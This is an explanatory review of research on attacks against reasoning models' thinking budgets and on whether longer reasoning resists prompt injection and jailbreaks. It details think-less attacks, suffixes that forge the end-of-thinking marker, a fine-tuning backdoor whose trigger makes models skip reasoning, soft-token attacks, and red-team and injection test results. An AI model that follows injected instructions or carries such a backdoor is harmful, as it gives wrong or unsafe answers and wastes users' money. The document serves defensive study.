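# Attacks That Manipulate a Reasoning Model's Thinking Budget

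## How a reasoning model's thinking budget is set

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking before it gives a final answer. It writes this thinking in tokens, which are words and word fragments. The number of reasoning tokens it uses on a question is its thinking budget. This varies widely with the question, and OpenAI puts the range for its own models at a few hundred to tens of thousands. The budget depends partly on the text the model receives, and the operator (the company or developer running the model) rarely writes all of that text. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways for an outsider to exploit this, by cutting the thinking short, diverting it to an irrelevant problem, or keeping it from ending. These attacks are also relevant to some developers' claim that a model is harder to manipulate when it uses more inference compute, the computation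 it uses while answering.

### Thinking, end marker, answer

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) divide a reasoning model's output into two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model generates reasoning tokens one at a time, each depending on the input and the reasoning tokens before it. In the response stage, the model generates its answer from the input and the finished reasoning. A special end-of-thinking marker separates the stages. The model generates this marker like any other token, so at every step there is some probability that the marker will come next.

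If hᵢ is the probability that the model ends its thinking at step i, given the input and everything it has written so far, then the chance that the thinking runs past n tokens is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). The input affects every hᵢ, so text that raises hᵢ slightly at each step can shorten the thinking a lot, and text that lowers it can prolong the thinking.

Users of commercial models mostly do not see the full reasoning. OpenAI withholds the reasoning tokens and bills them as output, while Anthropic and Google return a summary at most and charge for the full thinking. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, let users see all of it.

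Longer thinking often helps because a model can correct a mistake if it keeps going. In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. When the researchers blocked the end marker, it went through the word again and found three. But the extra tokens have to add something useful. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared pairs of reasoning traces that followed the same plan at different lengths. For models trained to reason, the longer version was no more accurate on 500 competition mathematics problems. Where longer traces did better, the extra text tended to be testing and verification.

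The effect of thinking length also depends on a question's difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model solved them. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model nearly always or almost never got right. On those it sometimes got right, accuracy peaked when the thinking was about as long as in a typical correct attempt, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was shorter or longer than that. An attacker presumably gains most by changing the length on questions the model sometimes gets right.

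### Requested effort, cap and realised length

"Thinking budget" can refer to any of three quantities. Requested effort is the level of thinking the operator asks for through a setting. The cap is a hard limit on the tokens the model may generate. Realised length is the number of reasoning tokens the model produces on a given input.

The three largest American developers offer effort as a short list of named levels. OpenAI has up to seven, from `none` to `max`, but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept `none`. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, from `low` to `max`, with `high` the default on Fable and `medium` on Opus. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists `low`, `medium` and `high` for Gemini 4, with `medium` the default.

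Within a level, all three let the model decide how much to think, and it spends fewer tokens on requests that look simple and more on those that look hard. Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". One reason it can only be a signal is that, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the service writes the effort value into the prompt, so the operator's setting reaches the model alongside all the other text in its context.

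By contrast, software enforces the cap regardless of what the model is doing. The cap covers both the thinking and the visible answer. If a model hits it while still thinking, OpenAI returns a response with the status "incomplete", and the customer may pay for the input and the reasoning without receiving an answer. OpenAI therefore advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Google notes that its cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking, so a low cap cuts answers short without making the model think less. For Gemini 4, the cap on an ordinary request is 65,536 tokens, and an operator who runs the request in the background can raise it to about a million. Agents call tools repeatedly during one task, and on Claude models each request in that loop has its own cap. Anthropic warns that the cap therefore does not limit the cost of the whole turn.

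The effort setting only loosely determines how long a response is. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, found that raising effort from 25 to 100 lengthened the average response from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on a 2026 high-school mathematics competition, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on a much harder set of problems. The setting reliably controls average length, as the report claims, but the choice of problems had a larger effect. Moving from the easier set to the harder one at a fixed setting multiplied the length by more than six, while raising the setting multiplied it by two to three. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found an even weaker effect in two other models. On arithmetic, token counts barely changed between effort levels, and on longer tasks they changed much less than they varied from task to task.

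Asking for a length in the prompt does not reliably control how long a model thinks. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The number of thinking tokens also varies by chance between runs of the same problem. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent identical mathematics problems to three commercial models six times each. In the most extreme case, the longest run used 9.7 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest.

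Difficulty explains much of the variation in thinking length between inputs, but irrelevant text also changes it, even without an attacker. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems alone, after a long stretch of Shakespeare, as the second turn of a conversation about something else, and paired with a second problem. The added context shortened thinking by up to 74%. On graduate-level science questions preceded by Shakespeare, the open model gpt-oss-120b went from 10,762 reasoning tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. On the same questions in the conversation setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview's thinking shrank by about three quarters, but its accuracy fell by less than one point.

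In the same study, when irrelevant text came first, Qwen3-32B's thinking was 12% shorter before its first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it, where checking happens. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens of thinking from a set of traces and let the model write them again. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. These rates are close to a direct measurement of the stopping probability, which the irrelevant text more than doubled. The researchers read the traces and found only brief remarks dismissing the irrelevant passage, with no sign that the model had misunderstood the task.

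### Budget forcing

An operator who controls the software that generates the tokens can override the model's own stopping point. Muennighoff and colleagues named the technique budget forcing, and it takes few steps:

1. The operator chooses a maximum number of reasoning tokens, a minimum, or both, and the software counts tokens as the model produces them.
2. If the count reaches the maximum, the software inserts the end marker, sometimes followed by a phrase introducing the final answer. The model then answers with whatever it has worked out so far.
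3. If the model is about to produce the end marker too early, the software blocks the marker and appends a word such as "Wait". The model continues from that word as though it had written it.

Researchers can also set an exact thinking length by repeating the third step until the count reaches the target and then allowing the marker, as *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) did. The cut in the second step still yields an answer, unlike the cap on a commercial service.

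Forced prolongation modestly improved the s1 model, which its developers had fine-tuned on only 1,000 worked examples. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics exam rose from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. The gains levelled off after the researchers had blocked the end marker about six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Telling the model in its prompt how many tokens to use failed because it could not count them reliably. When the researchers limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer, longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

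Budget forcing is mostly used by operators who host their own models. Customers of the commercial services described above can set an effort level and a cap, but not a minimum. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing in research to vary how long open models thought, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and test whether longer thinking makes them more robust.

### Where an attacker can write

An outsider normally cannot change the effort setting or the cap, which the operator sends as request parameters. But the actual length of the model's thinking also depends on text that an attacker can reach in three places.

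The user's own prompt is the most direct way to influence how much a model thinks. Anthropic documents that thinking is "promptable", meaning that a short plain-language sentence in a user's message can encourage or discourage Claude from thinking on that turn, independently of the operator's instructions. Anthropic says that discouraging thinking this way does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5, so the effect varies by model. Anthropic offers the feature for legitimate use, but any user of a chatbot built on the model can type such a sentence.

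An attacker who is not the user can put instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read during its task, which is called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in the files it loads, and recommends auditing them. Anthropic says that most of the reasoning in a tool-use loop typically comes right after new user input, and that later requests which only process tool results can skip thinking even at the highest effort levels. A fetched web page is a tool result, so the model may read hostile text at a step where it would have thought little anyway, which helps the attacker.

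The third place is the training data, where an attacker can plant examples that install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes one backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning and immediately give a wrong answer. This method requires more of the attacker, who must influence training and also get the trigger into the input later.

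### Two kinds of harm

The first harm is a wrong or unsafe answer. A model that stops early mainly skips checking its work, as the raspberry example suggests, and Rodionov and colleagues found that accuracy fell mostly on problems of medium and high difficulty. For an agent, a wrong answer can also be an action, such as following an injected instruction that it would have rejected on a second look.

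The second harm is excess cost and delay. Chen and colleagues found that thinking tokens made up most of the bill for most of the eight commercial models they tested, so lengthening the thinking raises the price almost in proportion. On one examination problem, with no attack involved, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, yet both gave the correct answer in a few hundred visible tokens. A user might therefore notice only a longer wait and a bigger bill after a successful attack on cost, since the answer could still be good. At scale, such requests also occupy hardware that other users need, which is why Wang and colleagues class these attacks with denial of service.

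Thinking that reaches the cap costs the operator money and may leave the user with no answer. Very long reasoning also sometimes lowers accuracy.

| Manipulation | What happens to the thinking | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Too little thinking (think-less attack) | The end marker comes early, often before the model has checked its first answer | A wrong or unsafe answer |
| Thinking about the wrong problem (decoy problem, nerd sniping) | Reasoning tokens go to an irrelevant or unproductive task | Excess cost and delay, sometimes with a wrong answer |
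| No stopping (overthinking attack) | The end marker comes very late, or only the cap ends the thinking | Excess cost and delay, and possibly no answer |

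## The argument that more thinking protects a model

An operator worried about manipulation might let the model think longer. The main evidence that this works comes from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of requested effort. On many tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

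Extra thinking avoids a weakness of adversarial training, the standard defence. In adversarial training, the developer chooses a set of possible changes to an input, then trains the model on the most damaging change in that set for each input. Attackers then look for changes outside the set. Asking for more reasoning does not require the developer to guess the attack beforehand. It also tends to improve answers to ordinary questions, whereas adversarial training often makes them worse.

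### Five premises

A reasoning trace that Zaremba and colleagues published shows how the defence is supposed to work. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had filled with 22 multiplication questions, all answered with 42. The model considered answering 42, but then returned to the instruction to ignore the passage, did the multiplication and gave the right answer, 3,498. A model that stopped sooner might have followed the pattern.

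An operator who relies on this has to assume five things, although the researchers do not list them in this form:

1. The defender decides how much the model thinks. If an attacker can bring the end marker forward, the model may never reach the step where it goes back to its instructions.
2. The thinking goes to the question that matters. Ten thousand tokens spent on an unrelated puzzle in the input do nothing to check that input against the rules.
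3. More thinking helps on each attacked input, not only on average.
4. The rule to be applied is clear. The model in the example had an explicit instruction to return to.
5. The thinking ends at a cost the defender can bear.

A lower average attack success rate at higher effort levels is good evidence that more thinking protects a model against attackers who ignore its thinking budget, but weak evidence that it protects against attackers who target it. In the experiments, researchers set the effort level and average the success rate over many attacks and over however long the model happened to think. An attacker instead looks for the single attack most likely to succeed, and the choice of attack also affects how long the model thinks.

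Later sections cover attacks on the length, direction and ending of the thinking, and the gap between average and individual results. Zaremba and colleagues themselves tested the premise about clear rules by comparing tasks with exact rules to tasks with vague ones.

### Arithmetic, web pages and soft tokens

Most of the experiments used an artificial task. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags and then posed a mathematics problem: a two-digit addition, a two-digit multiplication or a question from a standard set of competition problems. The attacker could write anything between the tags except the closing tag, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. A program could check exactly whether an attack had worked. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks or warn them about the form the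 attacks would take.

In the many-shot attack, the attacker fills the passage with many worked examples of the behaviour they want. Success rose with the number of examples, but for any fixed number it fell toward zero as reasoning increased. However, when the goal was to multiply the answer by seven, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, became more successful as reasoning increased, and only then declined. The researchers think a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instruction properly. A small increase in thinking can therefore help the attacker.

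The automated attack used a smaller reasoning model as the attacker. It wrote an attack, received a description of how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times. This is closer to what a persistent person would do. More reasoning by the target reduced the attack's success on the arithmetic tasks too.

The researchers then tested a task closer to an agent's work. They gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer, and injected instructions into the page telling the model to output a particular word. More injections made the attack stronger. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings, and it also approached zero when the model received a series of web results with the injection in the last one. The test was fairly easy for the defender, since the attacker only added instructions and left the correct answer on the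 page.

The hardest test used soft tokens. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, before processing it. An attacker with access to the model's weights can skip the text and insert arbitrary vectors. Zaremba and colleagues built this attack in three steps:

1. They collected samples of the model's own reasoning on a set of training problems, at various lengths.
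2. They used gradient descent to adjust the inserted vectors until that reasoning followed by the attacker's answer became as probable as possible.
3. They tested the finished vectors on problems that they had not used in the second step.

Customers of a commercial service can send only text, not vectors, so this attack is unrealistic, but it gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker could do. When the vectors could take any value, a handful of them succeeded almost every time, and some grew to more than 1,000 times the size of a normal embedding. When their size was capped at that of an ordinary token, more reasoning helped on nearly all the tasks, but attacks with enough vectors still worked well at every level of reasoning tested. More reasoning protected the model least when the mathematics problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

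In most of these experiments, the attacks did not much change how long the models reasoned, so the requested effort was a fair guide to the actual length of the reasoning. The same paper introduced the think-less attack, which does change that length.

### A blind test with forty red-teamers

Automated attacks can miss what people would try, so Zaremba and colleagues also recruited forty red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The researchers set the model to one of five effort levels, hid the level from the red-teamers, and randomised the order. The red-teamers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

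| Requested effort | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

This is probably the most persuasive result in the paper, because the attackers were human, adapted as they went and did not know which setting they faced. The effect was modest, though. Going from the lowest effort to the highest roughly doubled the work of finding an attack. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have fallen from about 9% to about 4%. Results were nearly the same across the three middle levels on direct attacks, and across the top three levels on transferred attacks, with 17, 16 and 15 successes out of 80.

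### When the rule is unclear

More reasoning did not help against some attacks on the models' rules about harmful content. The researchers took requests for harmful help from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and let the automated attacker rewrite them freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every effort level. The many-shot attack succeeded on the same requests less than 5% of the time. Rewording the requests in the past tense, as questions about how people used to do the harmful thing, raised that rate to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning did not appear to lower it.

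Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. Much of the information has both good and bad uses, and the automated attacker usually began by removing the bad purpose from the request, or did so soon after. In one example, a request for help with undetected plagiarism became a question about how people had plagiarised in the past. The model described copying without attribution and poor paraphrasing in general terms. The automatic grader counted this answer as a failure, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. They say that even human evaluators often disagree about such cases.

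The explanation is convenient for the researchers, since it blames the measurement and not the defence, but other results in the paper support it. They built another test from a subset of OpenAI's rules that leave no room for interpretation, and again let the attacker write any prompt. In that test, more reasoning did reduce the attacker's success. More reasoning also helped against 35 published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules, applied to 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies. The average quality of the worst tenth of responses to each request improved almost steadily with reasoning. The forty red-teamers were also attacking harmful-content rules, with expert human judges deciding what counted as a violation, and they too found it harder to succeed at the highest effort. The subject of the request therefore seems to matter less than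 whether the attacker can find a version that falls near the boundary of the rule.

The researchers compare the model to a judge and the developer's rules to the law. More time to think makes for a better judge, but the judge still has to work with the law as written. They list four things a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate the parts of its input, such as the user's instructions and the data it is reading.
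- Rules exist that cover the case and say how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows those rules.
- It can apply them to a case unlike those it met in training.

Their evidence on extra reasoning concerns only the last item.

Ambiguity can also affect prompt injection. The rule "Ignore instructions in the web page" is clear when the user wants one fact from the page. But if a user asks a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a file, the agent has to obey some of the text in the file and reject the rest. The arithmetic experiments avoided this difficulty by using tags to mark exactly which text to ignore.

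### The same test on open models

OpenAI disclosed little about how it had varied the models' reasoning, and outsiders could not examine o1. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing, so the attacker could not shorten the thinking. The design of the tests therefore guaranteed the premise that the defender decides how much the model thinks.

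They scored only the final answer, which corresponds to a service that hides its reasoning from the attacker. (When they scored the visible reasoning instead, longer budgets made the models less robust.) There were three tests:

- **Prompt injection.** Each item contained a main instruction, some data, and an unrelated instruction inside the data that the model should ignore. The model QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000.
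- **Prompt extraction.** The operator's prompt held a secret key, and the user's message tried to get the model to reveal it. QwQ-32B kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest. Zaremba and colleagues had not tested this kind of attack.
- **Harmful requests.** The models received unsafe requests from 45 categories, and another language model judged whether they had refused. Refusal rates barely moved. Qwen3-8B stayed around 70% across the whole range of budgets.

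Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to an explicit instruction to resist in their prompts, such as a direction not to follow any other instructions in the data. More reasoning tokens gave the model more opportunity to notice that instruction and act on it. Like the OpenAI researchers, they suggest that harmful requests did not show the same gains because such requests are inherently ambiguous. Their tests cannot quite establish this, because the rules in the two successful tests were both clear and written in the prompt, and either feature could explain the gains. Adding an explicit rule to the harmful-request test would help separate the two explanations.

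The replication shows the effect in models anyone can download, with a method anyone can repeat. It also shows the effect's limits in small models. At 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B still followed about one injected instruction in four, even though the dataset's instructions were fixed in advance and no attacker adjusted them after each failure.

### Robustness from training

The OpenAI study also found that more reasoning gave little protection against altered images. A version of o1 that could process images classified pictures that other researchers had altered to fool a different model, Google's Bard. The attack success rate was 46% at the lowest level of reasoning and 39% at the highest. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with these pictures and examines why reasoning helped so much less against them than against text attacks.

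The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that extra inference compute protects a model more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. The proposed explanation is that extra thinking helps by bringing the answer into line with a rule, such as "ignore the text in this image", but the model can apply the rule only if it can follow instructions while processing the attacked input. If the attack has pushed the input far from the model's training data, instruction-following breaks down, and thinking longer about the rule doesn't help. Training on similar attacks makes such inputs more familiar, so the rule starts to work again. The hypothesis predicts that models that are already robust gain the most from extra compute.

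McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that take images and text. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 had a light version applied to its image encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had a heavy version throughout. The attacker had full access to each model and used projected gradient descent. This method changes the pixels a little at a time to make a chosen output more probable, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

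The first experiment added a rule telling the model to disregard any text in the image. The researchers measured how improbable the attacker's target output remained after 100 steps, on a scale where higher means more robust. The rule raised the heavily trained model's score from 13.5 to 21.2. The lightly trained model's score rose only from 7.5 to 9.3, and this gain had nearly vanished after 300 steps. The untrained model's score fell from 6.4 to 2.9. In all three cases, the researchers had already written the start of the model's reply so that it complied with the rule, which shows that a compliant opening is not enough to stop an attack.

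In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the shape, colour or texture of an object and instructed it to trust an accurate text description over the image. They increased compute by repeating the description up to five times and counted the steps the attacker needed. In a third experiment, they used the Bard pictures again and compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning.

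| Model | Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, large pixel changes (no rule → description repeated five times) | Attack steps needed, smaller pixel changes (same comparison) | Accuracy on the Bard pictures (direct → reasoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 → 63.2 | No success in 100 steps | 62.0% → 73.0% |

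The heavily trained model's result under large changes most clearly supports the hypothesis. The lightly trained model seems to gain under smaller changes, which are closer to its training conditions, but the standard errors are about seven steps, nearly as large as the gain.

The results on the Bard pictures are less decisive than the researchers suggest. They report that reasoning significantly helped only the adversarially trained models. But the model without adversarial training also gained 6.5 points, against 9.5 for the lightly trained one, a difference of six pictures out of 200. The comparison with unaltered pictures is more informative. Reasoning improved the model without adversarial training by 12.5 points on unaltered pictures and about half as much on altered ones, while the two trained models gained about equally on both. Greater size did not make up for the lack of adversarial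 training, since Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model, went from 27.0% to only 27.5% on the altered pictures with reasoning.

Repeating a description in the prompt only loosely approximates thinking, and these three models are not reasoning models. The most relevant test is therefore the last one, on a reasoning model called InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to make it reason for up to thousands of tokens per picture. Accuracy on the altered pictures improved significantly only after they gave its image encoder light adversarial training. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With the trained encoder, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning. With the original encoder, it mentioned the snout four times, concluded that the snout was absent and answered wrongly, because more reasoning could not recover a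 feature that the encoder had failed to pass on.

If the hypothesis is right, the clear-rule premise holds only when the model can still apply the rule to the attacked input. The hypothesis would also explain some of the OpenAI results. Text attacks consist of ordinary words, which a language model knows well, whereas soft tokens a thousand times the normal size are unlike anything in its training. But McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks on images, mostly in small models, so applying the hypothesis to text injection is an extrapolation.

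### Thinking on and off in 2026

Since 2025, developers have worked hard to train models against prompt injection, and attackers have improved too. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, offer some evidence on whether thinking still helps. The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. It also covers two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking on and off.

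The security company Gray Swan ran the tests with Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its earlier attempts. Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of the attacker for coding. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded without Anthropic's separate injection detectors in place.

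| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, original attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Thinking lowered the success rate in four of the six comparisons, including both for computer use. The two exceptions are hard to interpret. Against the original attacker, Sonnet 5's rates are based on only 24 successes with thinking and 12 without, out of 8,000 attempts. For Opus 5, a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests diverts some coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of them in the test with the original attacker. Sonnet 5 is the cleaner comparison because none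 of its requests were diverted in that test. Thinking cut its rate by about half in the two tests where attacks succeeded often enough to compare.

A strong attacker still often succeeded against a thinking model. With thinking on, the stronger attacker found at least one successful attack on Sonnet 5 in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, compared with all 40 with thinking off. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, because it trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. The computer-use results are limited because they depend on few scenarios. With thinking on, successful attempts against Opus 5 fell from 100 to 5, but the 100 came from four scenarios and the 5 from one.

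The card also corrects an error in earlier system cards. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, because the default setting had changed. Those cards' comparisons of runs with and without thinking therefore don't show how thinking affects these models.

Comparing a model with thinking on and off gives only two data points, whereas the OpenAI researchers tested many levels of reasoning. The comparison also leaves out the most capable models. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 only with thinking on because customers cannot turn it off, and GPT-6.2 Astra has no setting without thinking either. To show whether more thinking still helps such models, developers would have to publish attack success rates at each effort level.

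OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still says that reasoning helps models "better resist attempts to bypass safety rules". However, OpenAI attributes the improvement in resistance to injection to adversarial training against an automated attacker. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 injection attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These headline figures give one rate per model, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the amount of thinking.

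## Attacks that make a model think less

The case for more thinking as a defence assumes that the defender controls how much the model thinks, but researchers have cut thinking short with both prompts and poisoned training data. A related kind of attack makes the service send the question to a weaker model, without manipulating the original one.

### The think-less experiment

Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview and o1-mini were easier to attack when they reasoned little, so they looked for a prompt that would make a model reason little at any effort setting. Human red-teamers found one. The researchers built it into a many-shot attack with 64 examples, which was enough to defeat the models at low levels of reasoning. They ran this think-less attack at each requested effort level alongside an ordinary many-shot attack, whose examples showed compliance with the attacker's goal.

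The think-less attack succeeded more often than the ordinary one, by a wide margin on o1-mini and a smaller one on o1-preview. It also shortened o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's, so the model that lost more thinking also failed more often. This fits the idea that the attack works by shortening the reasoning, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and one prompt. Zaremba and colleagues say that other prompts might fool o1-preview as well.

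The researchers also checked whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the models' reasoning. Most hardly changed its length, and some, such as soft tokens capped at the size of ordinary ones, made it longer. But the researchers had not designed these attacks to shorten reasoning, so the check provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do. They also note that a defender can monitor for unusually short reasoning.

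### Plain requests and planted triggers

The simplest attack is to ask the model not to think. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this on five open models by ending each prompt with a short request to answer without thinking. The model's thinking section came out empty 56.2% of the time on Marco-o1 and never on the other four.

But the request still shortened the other four models' average output by 10% to 20%. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the thinking disappeared entirely. An attacker may not need that much, since a model that stops slightly early can skip checking its answer.

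The researchers then planted a backdoor, which removed the thinking almost every time:

1. They started from a public collection of questions, each with written-out thinking and an answer.
2. In 200 examples, they added a trigger to the question and deleted the thinking, leaving only the answer. They left another 200 examples unchanged, so that the model would keep thinking on ordinary questions.
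3. They fine-tuned the model on all 400 examples, adjusting only a small part of its parameters.

The trigger was either a string of random tokens or a short, natural-sounding question. The table gives the results for the natural-sounding trigger. Output lengths are average token counts, including the answer.

| Model | Thinking skipped after a plain request | Output length (no request → request) | Thinking skipped after the backdoor trigger | Output length of backdoored model (no trigger → trigger) |
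|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | 1,957 → 1,771 | 97.7% | 1,487 → 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0% | 1,952 → 1,561 | 94.6% | 2,179 → 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1,820 → 1,579 | 92.9% | 1,900 → 70 |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 56.2% | 889 → 534 | 97.4% | 904 → 9 |
| QwQ 32B | 0% | 1,919 → 1,619 | 94.7% | 1,212 → 10 |

Without the trigger, the backdoored models still thought before answering more than 96% of questions and scored about as well as before on most tests, so someone trying them out would probably notice nothing. With the trigger, the 7B DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.2% on grade-school math, from 93.0% to 25.0% on a harder set of 500 problems, and from 32.1% to 12.5% on programming tasks.

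These losses are larger than losing only the benefit of reasoning training would explain. Marco-o1 is 17% more accurate on the 500 problems than the ordinary chat model it is based on, yet the trigger cut its accuracy from 89.0% to 23.8%. This is probably because an ordinary chat model still writes out some working in its answer, while the triggered model wrote about nine tokens in total.

The attacker needs to control the model's training, for example by backdooring a copy of a popular model and publishing it as an improved version. Zhu and colleagues could not test closed reasoning models, because developers did not yet let customers fine-tune them. The standard defences they tried mostly failed. A filter that looks for out-of-place words caught most of the random triggers but only 7% of the natural-sounding ones. A scanner for backdoored models rarely detected the backdoor in 24 affected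 models, and further training on 50 clean examples did not remove it. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) adds that defences that check a model's reasoning for errors or harmful logic cannot work when the reasoning is missing.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that a model's owner could use the trigger to save time and money on easy questions. As evidence, they report that it reduced the 7B DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.2% on basic mathematics problems and 82.7% on expert ones, relative to the untriggered scores. The small drop on basic problems is hard to reconcile with the same model's collapse on grade-school problems, which are also easy. An owner would need to test the trigger on their own questions before relying on it.

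### The marker that ends thinking

The same research group later found that an attacker could get the same effect without any training. In a talk, Wu (2025, *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*) explained that models such as DeepSeek-R1 use one marker to open their thinking and another to end it. If the end of the prompt makes the thinking look already opened and closed, the model may go straight to the answer, because it treats the end marker as a signal to answer even when an outsider wrote it.

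To turn this into an attack, the researchers searched for a suffix that made the model itself produce an empty thinking section. In one version, they guided the search with the target model's parameters. In the other, they searched on a substitute model and used the suffix on the target. Wu says both versions had a very high success rate but gives no figures. The second version matters more for commercial services because their parameters are secret, but Wu does not say whether the targets included any commercial models.

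Some developers deliberately let text in the prompt turn thinking off. *Qwen3* and similar hybrid models can answer with or without extended thinking, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes an interface in which a control token added to the user's question selects the mode. The switch is imperfect, because hybrid models with thinking off wrote longer answers than a model trained only to answer directly, and still used some of the reflective phrases typical of reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained from one base model for the study. With thinking off, the hybrid version was more accurate than the direct-answer version, but its outputs were much longer. An attacker who turns thinking off this way may therefore reduce it without removing it.

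A model doesn't always stop reasoning at the end-of-thinking marker. Operators insert this marker themselves in budget forcing and in "early exit" methods, which stop a model once its provisional answer seems settled. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, examined four open models and found that they sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer after such an insertion, then wrote a second end marker. Two of the models did this in 1% to 3% of cases. The other two, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and QwQ-32B, did it in 16% to 34% of cases, depending on the early-exit method.

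In a closer look at the DeepSeek model, this never happened when the model had ended its thinking on its own. It happened more often when the inserted marker cut off more of the reasoning, reaching about 40% when the marker removed nine tenths or more. The continued text contained self-correcting words such as "Wait" and tended to be longer when more reasoning had been cut off.

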